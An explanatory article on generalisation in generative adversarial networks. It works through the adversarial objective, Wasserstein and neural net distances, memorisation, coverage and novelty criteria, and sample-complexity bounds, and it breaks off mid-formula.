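# Generalisation in generative adversarial networks

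## The adversarial game and its finite-sample version

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new data, most often images, resembling a given collection. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator scores samples to separate real ones from generated ones. Training alternates between the two, so each improves against the other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and proved that, under ideal conditions, the generator learns to reproduce the distribution behind the data exactly.

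One of those conditions is unlimited data. Real training sets are finite, and a generator can match a finite set of examples well while its distribution remains far from the one that produced them. Researchers studying generalisation in GANs try to define what it means for a generator to have learned the distribution, and to determine how much data and what kind of discriminator this requires.

*Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have replaced GANs as the dominant method of high-fidelity synthesis. But engineers still use adversarial losses to compress a diffusion model into a generator that needs only one or a few steps, as in *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026). Adversarial losses also help train speech codecs, such as *ESDCodec* (2026), and image tokenizers, which turn pictures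 into discrete codes, such as the one described in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026).

### Distributions over images

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a 12,288-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like static. A distribution over images assigns a probability to every region of the space. The distribution of bedroom photographs, for example, puts almost all of its probability on the tiny part where the points look like bedrooms. The target distribution, μ, is the unknown distribution behind the training data. We have only n training examples x₁, …, xₙ, which the theory usually treats as independent draws from μ.

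The generator is a function G, computed by a neural network, that takes a list z of random numbers from a simple, known distribution, usually a Gaussian, and returns an image G(z). G is deterministic, but because z is random, the outputs follow a distribution ν, called the generated distribution, which depends on the network's weights. Sampling from ν only requires drawing z and applying G. Computing how probable a given image is under ν is generally infeasible, so the model can't be fitted in the classical way, by choosing the weights that make the training examples most probable.

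The discriminator avoids this problem because it needs only samples. In the original version, it is a function D that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

### The original objective and its optimal discriminator

The two networks share one score. Writing E for an average, with x coming from μ and z from the noise distribution, it is

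V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. If the discriminator assigns probability 1 to every real image and 0 to every generated one, V is 0, its highest possible value. If it outputs ½ for every image, V is log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, about −1.386 (all logarithms here are natural).

What is the best discriminator against a fixed generator, if D may be any function at all? Suppose that μ and ν have densities μ(x) and ν(x), meaning probability per unit of volume around x. Then

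V(G, D) = ∫ [μ(x) log D(x) + ν(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.

Since D is unrestricted, its value at one image places no constraint on its value at another, and one can maximise the integrand separately at every x. Write a for μ(x), b for ν(x) and y for D(x). The expression a log y + b log(1 − y) has derivative a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b), and because the expression is concave this is its maximum. So the optimal discriminator is

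D⋆(x) = μ(x) / (μ(x) + ν(x)),

the real density over the sum of the real and generated densities. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, later proved that no other discriminator does equally well, provided the generated density is positive everywhere (functions that differ only on a set of measure zero count as the same).

Putting D⋆ back into V shows what the generator is then minimising. Let M = (μ + ν)/2 be the even mixture of the two distributions. D⋆(x) equals ½ · μ(x)/M(x), so the first average becomes −log 2 plus the average of log(μ(x)/M(x)) under μ. That last quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(μ‖M), a standard measure of how badly M approximates μ. The second average gives −log 2 + KL(ν‖M) in the same way. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is half the sum of the two,

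JS(μ, ν) = ½ KL(μ‖M) + ½ KL(ν‖M),

and therefore

max over D of V(G, D) = 2 JS(μ, ν) − log 4.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if and only if the two distributions are equal, and it is at most log 2 (about 0.693). The best generator against an optimal, unrestricted discriminator therefore has ν = μ, in which case D⋆ equals ½ everywhere.

A case with two outcomes makes the formula concrete. Suppose that only two images exist, a cat and a dog, and that the target distribution gives each a probability of 0.5. The generator currently produces the cat 90% of the time. The optimal discriminator gives the cat 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.357 and the dog 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.833: a dog is probably real, because the generator so seldom makes one. The score is

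0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 ≈ −1.183.

This score is 0.203 above the minimum of −1.386, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.102. If an update reduces the generator's share of cats to 70%, the optimal discriminator's outputs become 0.417 and 0.625, the score falls to −1.344 and the divergence falls to 0.021. At 50%, both outputs are ½ and the divergence is zero.

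### The Wasserstein distance and its relatives

This objective has a weakness that the cat and dog example does not show, because both distributions there put weight on the same two images. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) considered distributions that do not overlap. Let μ be uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane, and let ν be uniform on a copy of that segment shifted sideways by θ. For every nonzero θ, however small, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is log 2. A generator that is slightly off therefore gets the same score as one that is far off, and the score does not indicate which way to move. Image distributions are plausibly in this situation. A generator whose noise has far fewer coordinates than an image can only reach a thin surface in image space. If the real images also lie near a thin surface, the two surfaces will usually intersect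 in a negligible set of points or not at all.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein distance instead. If each distribution is a heap of sand with total mass 1, the Wasserstein distance W(μ, ν) is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the mass moved times the distance it travels. For the two line segments it equals |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the generator approaches the target. In the cat-and-dog case, if the two images are at distance 1 from each other, the generator with 90% cats has to move 0.4 of its mass from cat to dog, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4.

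A discriminator comes in through a second way of computing the same number, which needs the notion of a Lipschitz function. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if the difference between f(x) and f(y) is never larger than the distance between x and y. In one dimension this means a graph with no stretch steeper than slope 1. A K-Lipschitz function may be K times as steep. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem states that

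W(μ, ν) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))].

In the cat and dog example, the function f that is 0 on the cat and 1 on the dog is as steep as the rule permits. Its average is 0.5 under the target and 0.1 under the generator, so the difference is again 0.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an even simpler example with two point masses on a line, at 0 and t > 0, where f(x) = −x attains the distance t.

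The Wasserstein objective trains f to make this difference large and G to make it small. f no longer classifies anything and its values need not lie between 0 and 1, so Arjovsky and colleagues called it a critic. Here, "discriminator" includes the critic, because it plays the same role.

Nothing in the construction depends on the test functions being 1-Lipschitz. For any class F of functions, the integral probability metric (IPM) is the largest gap that a member of the class can find between the averages under the two distributions:

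d_F(μ, ν) = sup over f in F of |E[f] under μ − E[f] under ν|.

("Sup" is the maximum, or the value approached when no single function attains it.) Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, list common IPMs. If F contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, the IPM is the total variation distance, which ignores how far apart two images are. If F contains the 1-Lipschitz functions, it is the Wasserstein distance. Enlarging F never decreases the metric, and shrinking F can hide differences that a larger class would detect. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a φ-divergence, not an IPM. φ-divergences compare two distributions through the ratio of their densities, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial measure in both families.

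### What training optimises in practice

All the averages over μ so far are out of reach, because μ is unknown. Training replaces them with averages over the examples. This amounts to swapping μ for the empirical distribution μ̂, which gives probability 1/n to each of the n training examples and none to anything else. With m draws of noise z₁, …, zₘ, the original game becomes

min over G, max over D of (1/n) Σᵢ log D(xᵢ) + (1/m) Σⱼ log(1 − D(G(zⱼ))),

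and the Wasserstein version becomes

min over G, max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ f(G(zⱼ)).

A training run can draw fresh noise at every step, so only computing time limits how closely it can estimate averages under ν, but the sum over images uses the same n images throughout.

Suppose the cat-and-dog training set has ten pictures, seven of them cats. A generator that solves the sample problem perfectly against an unrestricted discriminator produces 70% cats. Its training score is the ideal −log 4, but its true divergence from the target is the 0.021 computed above. About a third of all samples of ten are at least this lopsided. With a thousand pictures the split would almost always be close to even, so more data quickly fixes the problem here. It doesn't do the same for photographs, because practically no photograph occurs twice. In that case μ̂ is concentrated on n isolated points,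 and a generator that matches it perfectly reproduces the training set.

In practice, the maximum also covers a smaller class of functions than the theory assumes, because D or f is a network with a fixed architecture and training searches only the functions that network can compute. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, called the resulting measure the neural net distance. It is an IPM, or its counterpart with a logarithm or another loss, whose test functions are the discriminators of the given architecture. Training a GAN reduces the neural net distance between μ̂ and ν.

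The Wasserstein objective also requires the network to be Lipschitz. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Clipping guarantees that every function the network can compute is K-Lipschitz for some K. But as *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) points out, the clipped networks are only a subset of the K-Lipschitz functions. The maximum of the objective over clipped networks is therefore at most K times the Wasserstein distance, and may be much less.

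Training also updates the generator before the inner maximisation is solved. The 2014 algorithm draws a small batch of training examples and a batch of noise, takes one gradient ascent step on the discriminator's weights, then takes one descent step on the generator's weights, and repeats. Arjovsky and colleagues took five critic steps for each generator step, on batches of 64. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects generated images, which leaves log(1 − D(G(z))) nearly flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a stronger gradient but means that the generator no longer descends the function in the theorem.

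Recent objectives have moved further from the original game. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss −log sigmoid(D(x) − D(G(z))), which directly compares D's score for a real image with its score for a generated one. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The paper adds penalties on the steepness of D around real and generated images. The loss and penalties are still estimated on small batches, with alternating updates to D and G.

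### The premises of the 2014 guarantee

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that ν converges to μ if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update of ν improves the resulting score. For any fixed D, the score V is linear in ν, so its maximum over D is convex in ν. This maximum has a single lowest point at ν = μ, which small enough steps reach. The proof assumes an unlimited discriminator, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, none of which holds in practice.

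A real discriminator has a fixed number of parameters, so it may be unable to compute D⋆. Biau and colleagues therefore describe the unrestricted class as an idealisation. If the discriminator cannot compute D⋆, its score after training can fall below 2 JS(μ, ν) − log 4, so a low score no longer shows that the divergence is low.

The training data are also finite, which makes an unlimited discriminator a liability. A function that answers 1 on the n training images and 0 everywhere else gets the top score of 0 against any generator that never hits a training image exactly, even one with ν = μ. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated the updates partly because optimising D to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit. Arora and colleagues started their theory of generalisation from the failure of both premises.

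Training changes ν only indirectly, through the weights of G. The score is convex in ν but not in the weights, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs states that the convergence result does not apply to networks. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the Wasserstein objective neither restores convexity nor ensures that a neural critic finds the best test function. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged the lack of a guarantee in 2014 and pointed to the good performance of neural networks in practice. Twelve years later, Lin and colleagues still assume "infinite capacity and perfect optimization" when they claim that adversarial training matches the target exactly.

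Kühl and Gottschalk (2026) show in *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* that, for distributions on the unit cube with densities that are positive everywhere, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the target and the learned distribution is at most the sum of four errors. Two come from the limits of the generator and discriminator classes, and two from the finite samples of data and noise. The bound assumes that the generator solves the finite-sample problem exactly, so any error left by gradient training is additional.

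## What it can mean to have learned a distribution

Kühl and Gottschalk judge a generator by its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target. Other researchers use "generalisation" to mean that the training score is accurate, that a given kind of network can't distinguish the samples from real ones, that the samples are varied, that they are original, or that the results don't depend on which particular images were in the training set. A generator can meet some of these six criteria while failing others badly.

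Five imagined generators help to separate them. Let the target μ be a distribution over greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so each image is a point with d = 10,000 coordinates. There are ten equally likely kinds of image, or modes. Each mode is a round Gaussian cloud whose points lie about 1 from its centre, and any two centres are 10 apart. The training set has n = 50,000 images. Real photographs don't form round clouds, but this target makes the arithmetic easy. In so many dimensions, two independent draws from the same cloud are almost always about √2 ≈ 1.4 apart, and even the nearest of several thousand is hardly closer. The generators are:

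- **Replay**, which picks one of the training images at random, so that ν = μ̂.
- **Blurred replay**, which picks a training image and adds faint random noise that moves it by 0.1.
- **The fresh list**, which picks at random from 50,000 other images. Somebody drew these from μ before training began, and none of them is in the training set.
- **The half-blind generator**, which draws perfectly from five of the modes and never produces the other five.
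- **The exact generator**, with ν = μ.

### The generalisation gap

Arora and colleagues took their definition from supervised classification, where training generalises if the error on the training data stays close to the error on new data. Let ν̂ be a finite batch of samples from ν, drawn once ν is fixed. Then ν generalises under a distance d, with error ε, if with high probability

|d(μ, ν) − d(μ̂, ν̂)| ≤ ε.

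Training can measure and reduce only the second distance, although the first is the one that matters. The batch ν̂ is limited to polynomially many samples so that training can finish in reasonable time. The definition doesn't require either distance to be small.

For the five generators, with a large batch ν̂, the Wasserstein distances come out roughly as follows.

| Generator | True distance W(μ, ν) | Distance on samples W(μ̂, ν̂) | Gap |
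|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Blurred replay | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Fresh list | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Half-blind | 5 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Exact | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The exact generator ties with replay for the largest gap. Its samples lie about 1.4 from the nearest training images, as any fresh draws from μ would, so it looks no better on samples than the fresh list. The fresh list is a far poorer generator, but it has almost no gap because its two distances are equally large. These results arise because μ̂ is far from μ, which Arora and colleagues proved for a single Gaussian. With any polynomial number of examples, the Wasserstein distance between μ and μ̂ is at least 1.1, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, its maximum.

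Under the neural net distance, the gap is small for all five, provided that n is large enough for the size of the discriminator, because a small network can't compute any function whose average over the training images differs much from its average over μ. The gap is small even for the half-blind generator, which a discriminator can easily detect by outputting 1 on the five missing modes and 0 elsewhere. The averages of that function under target and generator differ by about ½, both on the samples and on the full distributions. A small gap therefore shows only that the training score is close to the true one, and both can be very bad.

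### Strong distances and limited tests

A stricter notion requires the generated and target distributions to be close in a strong distance, meaning one that is small only when the two are nearly the same. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, prefer the Wasserstein distance to the Kullback-Leibler divergence because the Kullback-Leibler divergence would require a generator to recover the target's support exactly.

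Only the exact generator passes by either standard, but the ranking of the others depends on the distance, so a claim that a generator is close to the target means little unless it names the distance. In Wasserstein distance the half-blind generator is by far the worst, because half of its mass has to move a distance of 10. In Jensen-Shannon divergence it is the best of the four failures. Its divergence is 0.22, because it has twice the density of μ on five modes and none on the rest, while replay has the maximum divergence of 0.69.

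A weaker requirement is that no test from a chosen class separates ν from μ by more than a small amount. If the class consists of all 1-Lipschitz functions, this is Wasserstein closeness again. If it contains only networks that are small relative to n, then replay and the fresh list pass, as does blurred replay when its noise is too faint for the networks to detect, but the half-blind generator fails. Using a larger class of networks may still not guarantee Wasserstein closeness, since Chen and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some simple generators fool every discriminator of polynomial size while staying far from the target in Wasserstein distance.

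Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, explain why replay is so hard to detect. If m samples are enough to estimate a measure of quality, that measure can hardly distinguish a good generator from a stored list of m² of its outputs, because m draws from the list will often contain no repeat. They compared a GAN with replay of its training set on two popular measures, both based on features from a pretrained image classifier, and replay did better on both. On the Inception Score, where higher is better, the GAN got 6.49 and replay 11.3. On the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to held-out images, where lower is better, the GAN got 38.6 and replay 5.63. The GAN did better when they trained a new network to separate generated images from real ones and scored it on held-out data. On that measure, where lower is better, the GAN got 12.9 and replay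 14.7. Training a network can use around ten million samples, which is enough for it to overfit to the repeated images.

One proposed minimum standard is that the generator's distribution ν should be closer to the target μ than the training set's empirical distribution μ̂ is, so that d(μ, ν) < d(μ, μ̂) for some distance d. This is a sensible baseline, but it has the weaknesses of the chosen d. If d cannot distinguish the training set from the target, hardly any generator can do better than reproducing the training data.

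### Coverage and novelty

Coverage is whether the generator reaches all of the target. One can measure it by counting the regions or modes reached, or the distinct outputs (the support size), and the two counts can lead to different conclusions. Replay reaches all ten modes but can produce only 50,000 images, while the half-blind generator can keep producing new images but misses half of the target.

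*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) uses two curves to compare the generated distribution with the real one. α-precision is the probability that a generated sample falls among the most typical fraction α of the real distribution. β-recall is the fraction of real samples covered by the most typical fraction β of the generated distribution. If α-precision equals α and β-recall equals β at every level, the two densities must be identical. The full curves together therefore give a strong notion of having learned the distribution, while a single recall figure gives a much weaker one.

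A model can also cover a target well without learning its density well. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that, for smooth enough data surfaces, a diffusion model with only a coarse estimate of the score can cover the surface at a much finer scale. The score is the gradient of the log density, which guides the removal of noise.

Novelty depends on how the outputs relate to the training images, and the target serves only as a reference. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses a common definition, in which a sample counts as memorised if its squared distance to the nearest training image is at most c times its squared distance to the second nearest, for a fixed c between 0 and 1. For blurred replay the ratio of these squared distances is about 0.1²/1.4², or 0.005, so its outputs count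 as memorised at any ordinary threshold, although none is an exact copy of a training image. For the fresh list, the half-blind generator and the exact generator, the ratio is close to 1.

Pixel distances between images can fail to reveal memorisation. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) reports that shifting a small image by two pixels was enough to change its nearest neighbour in the training set. A model that stores slightly transformed training images can therefore pass a check based on pixel distance. Outputs also need not stay far from the training data, because new real images sometimes come close to it too. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) points out that the right comparison is with another independent sample from the target distribution.

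Novelty and coverage are independent if coverage is measured by counting modes. Replay covers every mode but produces nothing new. The half-blind generator produces only new images but misses half the modes. The exact generator produces new images and covers every mode, while a generator that replays the training images of a single mode does neither. A diversity score therefore can't rule out copying, nor can a low rate of copying rule out mode collapse.

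Actual models mix these cases. According to *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), the same diffusion model can copy where training examples are sparse and produce new samples where they are dense. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes a kind of sample that resembles the fresh list. These "spurious" samples are far from every training image, so a check against the training set alone would count them as novel, but they have near-duplicates among the model's own outputs. In diffusion models trained on increasingly large datasets, their share rose and then fell at the boundary between memorising and generalising.

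### Agreement between separately trained models

The last notion can be tested without access to the target distribution, by training the same kind of model on two disjoint samples and checking whether the results agree. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to diffusion models, using subsets of 1 to 100,000 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Both models started from the same noise. With up to 100 training images, each model reproduced faces from its own subset. With 1,000, the outputs were distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the closest images in either subset.

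This is stronger evidence than a comparison of average errors, because the two models had no training image in common. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance between models, a definition they call "agnostic to model bias". The fresh list shows that low variance does not guarantee accuracy. Because the list is fixed before training, two runs on different data agree perfectly, even though neither has learned anything from its data. Two half-blind generators also agree if they miss the same half.

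The samples must be disjoint, because models trained on the same images can also agree by memorising them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found this with diffusion models in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, where the models that memorised all reproduced the same training images. They found no comparable agreement between two kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and took this as a sign that GANs don't capture the underlying distribution.

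Two GANs can give different images for the same noise vector and still have learned the same distribution. If R is a rotation and z is Gaussian noise, Rz has the same distribution as z. The generators G(z) and G(Rz) therefore have the same generated distribution, yet give different images for almost every z. The adversarial objective depends only on the distribution, so nothing in it makes two training runs assign the same image to the same noise. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (Asperti and Tonelli, 2022) offers some evidence that such differences occur. For generators of faces, including GANs, a simple linear map could usually translate one model's noise vectors into another's while preserving pose, colours and background. As few as 150 faces were enough to fit such a map. For GANs, then, agreement should mean that the distributions match, whatever image each noise vector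 produces.

Even full agreement between the models does not show how much of the target they have learned. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, calculate this exactly for a simple model. Their target is a Gaussian with covariance I + βuuᵀ. Its variance is 1 in every direction except along one hidden direction u, where it is 1 + β. The direction u represents the main latent factor in the data, such as the lighting in a set of photographs. Training estimates the covariance from n examples and adds σ² to the variance in every direction as regularisation. The generator outputs Σ̂^½ z, where Σ̂ is the resulting covariance. Maillard and Goldt track three quantities, called order parameters, as γ = n/d grows.

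**Memorisation**, m, is the highest cosine similarity (ignoring sign) between a generated sample and any training example, averaged over z. It is 1 with a single training example and, when d is very large, falls like √(2 log n / (n(1 + σ²))) as n grows. With a thousand examples and no regularisation, it is about 0.12.

**Convergence**, q, is the cosine similarity between the outputs of two models trained on disjoint samples and given the same z. It is

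q = (E√(λ + σ²))² / (1 + σ²),

where λ ranges over the eigenvalues of the sample covariance, whose distribution random matrix theory supplies. Without regularisation, the formula gives about 0.23 at n = d/4, 0.72 at n = d and 0.94 at n = 4d. Neither β nor u appears in it, because one direction among d has a vanishing effect on the similarity of whole samples.

**Latent recovery**, Q, is the overlap between the directions of largest variance in the two models. It is zero until γ reaches 1/β², and from there on

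Q = (β²γ − 1) / (β(1 + βγ)).

When the latent factor is strong (β = 4), the models begin to find it at n = d/16, and at n = d/4 their overlap is already 0.38, higher than the convergence of 0.23. When the factor is weak (β = ½), they only begin to find it at n = 4d. Just below that threshold, the two models' outputs have a similarity of 0.94, but their leading directions are unrelated. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that both models had learned the target, although neither had found the main factor behind it.

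Maillard and Goldt also relate each kind of agreement to a different distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence per dimension between the learned distribution and a target with the same regularisation lies between −½ log q and 2(1 + log(1 + σ⁻²))(1 − q). It therefore goes to zero as the outputs converge, whether or not the models have recovered u. The maximum-sliced distance, which compares two distributions along the single direction in which they differ most, depends instead on latent recovery. It shrinks like ½√(β(1 + β)(1 − Q)) as Q approaches 1.

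The link between convergence and divergence depends on the Gaussian form. Maillard and Goldt note that two models of a target with several modes can capture the same subset of modes and agree closely, while both remain far from the target.

They checked the distinction on diffusion models trained on CelebA. The plain overlap Q was useless because a few coarse patterns dominate the variance of natural images, and any two models learn them immediately. After they corrected for this by measuring correlations between spatial frequencies, the overlap showed a sharp transition, including in the images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. They didn't test GANs, and the sample sizes in the formulas apply to the linear model. The warning about what agreement can hide should still carry over to GANs, since it requires only that two models miss the same things.

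### The verdicts

In this table, agreement means agreement between distributions, the limited discriminators are small relative to n, and each gap is the one Arora and colleagues define.

| Generator | Small gap, Wasserstein | Small gap, neural net distance | Close in a strong distance | Fools limited discriminators | Coverage | Novelty | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | No | Yes | No | Yes | All modes, 50,000 images | No | No |
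| Blurred replay | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the noise is faint enough | All modes, 50,000 tiny clusters | No | No |
| Fresh list | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | All modes, 50,000 images | Yes | Yes |
| Half-blind | No | Yes | No | No | Five modes of ten | Yes | Yes, if both miss the same half |
| Exact | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full | Yes | Yes |

The fresh list does alarmingly well. Only closeness in a strong distance and a count of distinct outputs expose it.

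### What carries over from supervised learning

Comparing training and test data is mostly enough to judge whether a classifier generalises. The test error is the quantity of interest, and it is high for a classifier that has merely memorised its training labels. Part of this carries over to generators. For any fixed test function, ordinary statistics can be used to compare the averages over training images and held-out images. One can also train a new discriminator against held-out images, as Gulrajani and colleagues did, and estimate a distance to the target that the generator had no chance to fit.

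*On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) points out that GANs can't be checked in the usual way, by the probability a model assigns to held-out examples. Measuring the distance between a model's samples and held-out data penalises memorisation only if the training set itself is far from the target distribution in that distance. Under FID, replaying the training set is nearly optimal even on test data. Gulrajani and colleagues conclude that it is then unclear what anyone would gain from generalising.

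A perfect fit also means something different for a generative model than for a regression model. A regression model that fits every training label exactly, noise included, can still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* that the exact minimiser of a diffusion model's training objective reproduces the training set, so the model can generalise only by not reaching it. The same is true of a GAN trained against an unrestricted discriminator. The same paper also proves that, for a simplified class of diffusion models, driving the training loss to zero need not produce copies. These models lose the structure of the data instead, so overfitting the objective, copying the samples and missing the target distribution are separate failures.

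Perhaps the most awkward finding for the usual comparison of training and test loss is that a model can improve on unseen data while relying more heavily on individual training examples. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 diffusion models, each on a separate set of 1,024 small greyscale images of faces. The models' outputs were most alike early in training. They then diverged, with each model's moving closer to its own training faces, while the loss on held-out images kept falling. A standard test for copying flagged fewer than one sample in a thousand.

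### Which notion suits which purpose

A developer who compares models by their training scores needs a small generalisation gap, because otherwise the scores don't reflect the target distribution. If people will only look at the pictures, passing a limited class of tests may be enough. Arora and colleagues suggest that if the visual cortex works like a network of moderate capacity, closeness in neural net distance could in principle make samples look real even when the GAN has not learned the distribution.

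Coverage matters more when the samples will train another model or stand in for rare cases, since a generator that misses half of the target would supply no examples from that half. But one can reasonably ask for only so much coverage. Gulrajani and colleagues point out that a natural image distribution may contain something like 10⁵⁰ distinct images, so no finite batch could confirm that a generator covers them all, and no use that relies on finite batches needs it to.

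Privacy and copyright require novel outputs, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues' results on faces suggest a strict standard, that outputs should be no closer to the training data than fresh real samples are. Agreement between models is useful when nobody can measure the distance to the target distribution, as is usually the case with photographs. It shows how much the result depends on the particular training sample, but it doesn't reveal errors that the models share.

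Scientific uses generally need a strong distance. If W(μ, ν) is small, the average of any 1-Lipschitz quantity over generated data differs from its true average by at most W(μ, ν). The right distance depends on what the scientist wants to learn. Maillard and Goldt give the example of a social network whose members fall into communities. A generator could reproduce how many connections people have but miss the communities altogether, so it would be adequate for sampling but misleading as a model of the network.

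## How many samples are needed

A generator close to the target in a strong distance would satisfy almost any user, but getting that close can take an impossible amount of data. Arora and colleagues showed that this is true even for a simple target, a high-dimensional Gaussian. They also proved that far fewer samples are enough if the distance counts only the differences that a discriminator of limited size can detect.

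### A Gaussian in many dimensions

Let μ be N(0, I/d), so an image drawn from μ has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Its squared length averages 1 and varies little when d is large, so nearly all images then lie close to the unit sphere.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between μ and the empirical distribution μ̂ is log 2, however large n is. A Gaussian gives probability 0 to any finite set of points, while μ̂ puts all its probability on the n training points. The even mixture M = (μ + μ̂)/2 therefore has half the density of μ away from those points and half the probability of μ̂ at each of them. Both Kullback-Leibler terms are then log 2, and so is their average. This holds for any dimension d, even for a trillion samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian, which would approximate it very closely by most other standards.

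Blurring the points does not help much. Arora and colleagues took two independent samples of size n from the same Gaussian and blurred both with noise from N(0, σ²I/d). With high probability, the divergence between the blurred samples stays above log 2 − 1/n if σ is below a small constant divided by √(log n). The points are so far apart that noise this small creates little overlap between the two samples.

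The dimension does matter for the Wasserstein distance. If x and y are independent draws, each coordinate of x − y has variance 2/d, so the squared distance between them is 2 on average. The probability that the distance is below 1.2 shrinks exponentially as d grows. Adding up this probability over all n training points shows that a fresh draw lies more than 1.2 from every one of them with probability at least 1 − n·exp(−cd), for some constant c > 0. Transporting μ to μ̂ moves all the mass onto training points, so the average distance moved is at least 1.2(1 − n·exp(−cd)). This bound exceeds 1.1 when d is large and n is at most polynomial in d.

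For d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, the squared distance between two draws has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.05. With n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the smallest of the n squared distances from a fresh point to the training points is about 1.81, so the nearest training point is about 1.35 away. More data would hardly change this. By the standard tail bound, the chance that two given draws lie within 1.2 of each other is below 10⁻³², so even with 10³⁰ training images, a fresh point would be more than 1.2 from all of them with probability above 99%.

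A fresh draw from the target distribution lies about 1 from the origin but about √2 from each of the 50,000 genuine samples. Two random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the origin and any two draws form a right triangle with short sides of about 1 and a hypotenuse of about √2. A generator that always outputs the origin is therefore closer to the target than one that replays the 50,000 samples.

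| Generator | Distance to the target, W(μ, ν) | Distance to the training set, W(μ̂, ν) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1.35 to 1.41 |
| Always the origin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replay | 1.35 to 1.41 | 0 |

A developer who could perfectly minimise the Wasserstein distance to the training set would choose replay. Without replay, they would choose the constant generator over the exact one.

As with the five generators compared earlier, the definition of generalisation fails because the exact generator scores badly on samples and replay scores well. A batch of 50,000 outputs from the exact generator is at least 1.3 from the training set, since even the closest of the 2.5 billion pairs of points is about that far apart. The Jensen-Shannon divergence fails in the same way, giving the exact generator the worst possible score on samples, log 2, and replay a score close to the best.

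*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) derives the same exponential requirement for a uniform distribution over a bounded region, so the requirement isn't unique to the Gaussian. But 1.35 is not an estimate for actual photographs, because they vary in far fewer directions than 3,072 independent coordinates would allow, and the rates are better for such data.

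The function f(x) that exposes replay is the negative of the distance from x to the nearest training point. It is 1-Lipschitz, and its average is 0 over the training set and about −1.35 over μ. To compute f directly, a discriminator would have to store all 50,000 images, or 154 million numbers. A much smaller network cannot store an arbitrary training set of that size, so limiting the discriminator's size should remove tests of this kind.

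### The theorem for neural net distance

Arora and colleagues made this precise for a general training score. Let φ be the function applied to the discriminator's output, such as a logarithm in the original game or φ(t) = t in the Wasserstein version. The distance is the largest value, over all discriminators D of the given architecture, of

E[φ(D(x))] + E[φ(1 − D(x′))] − 2φ(½),

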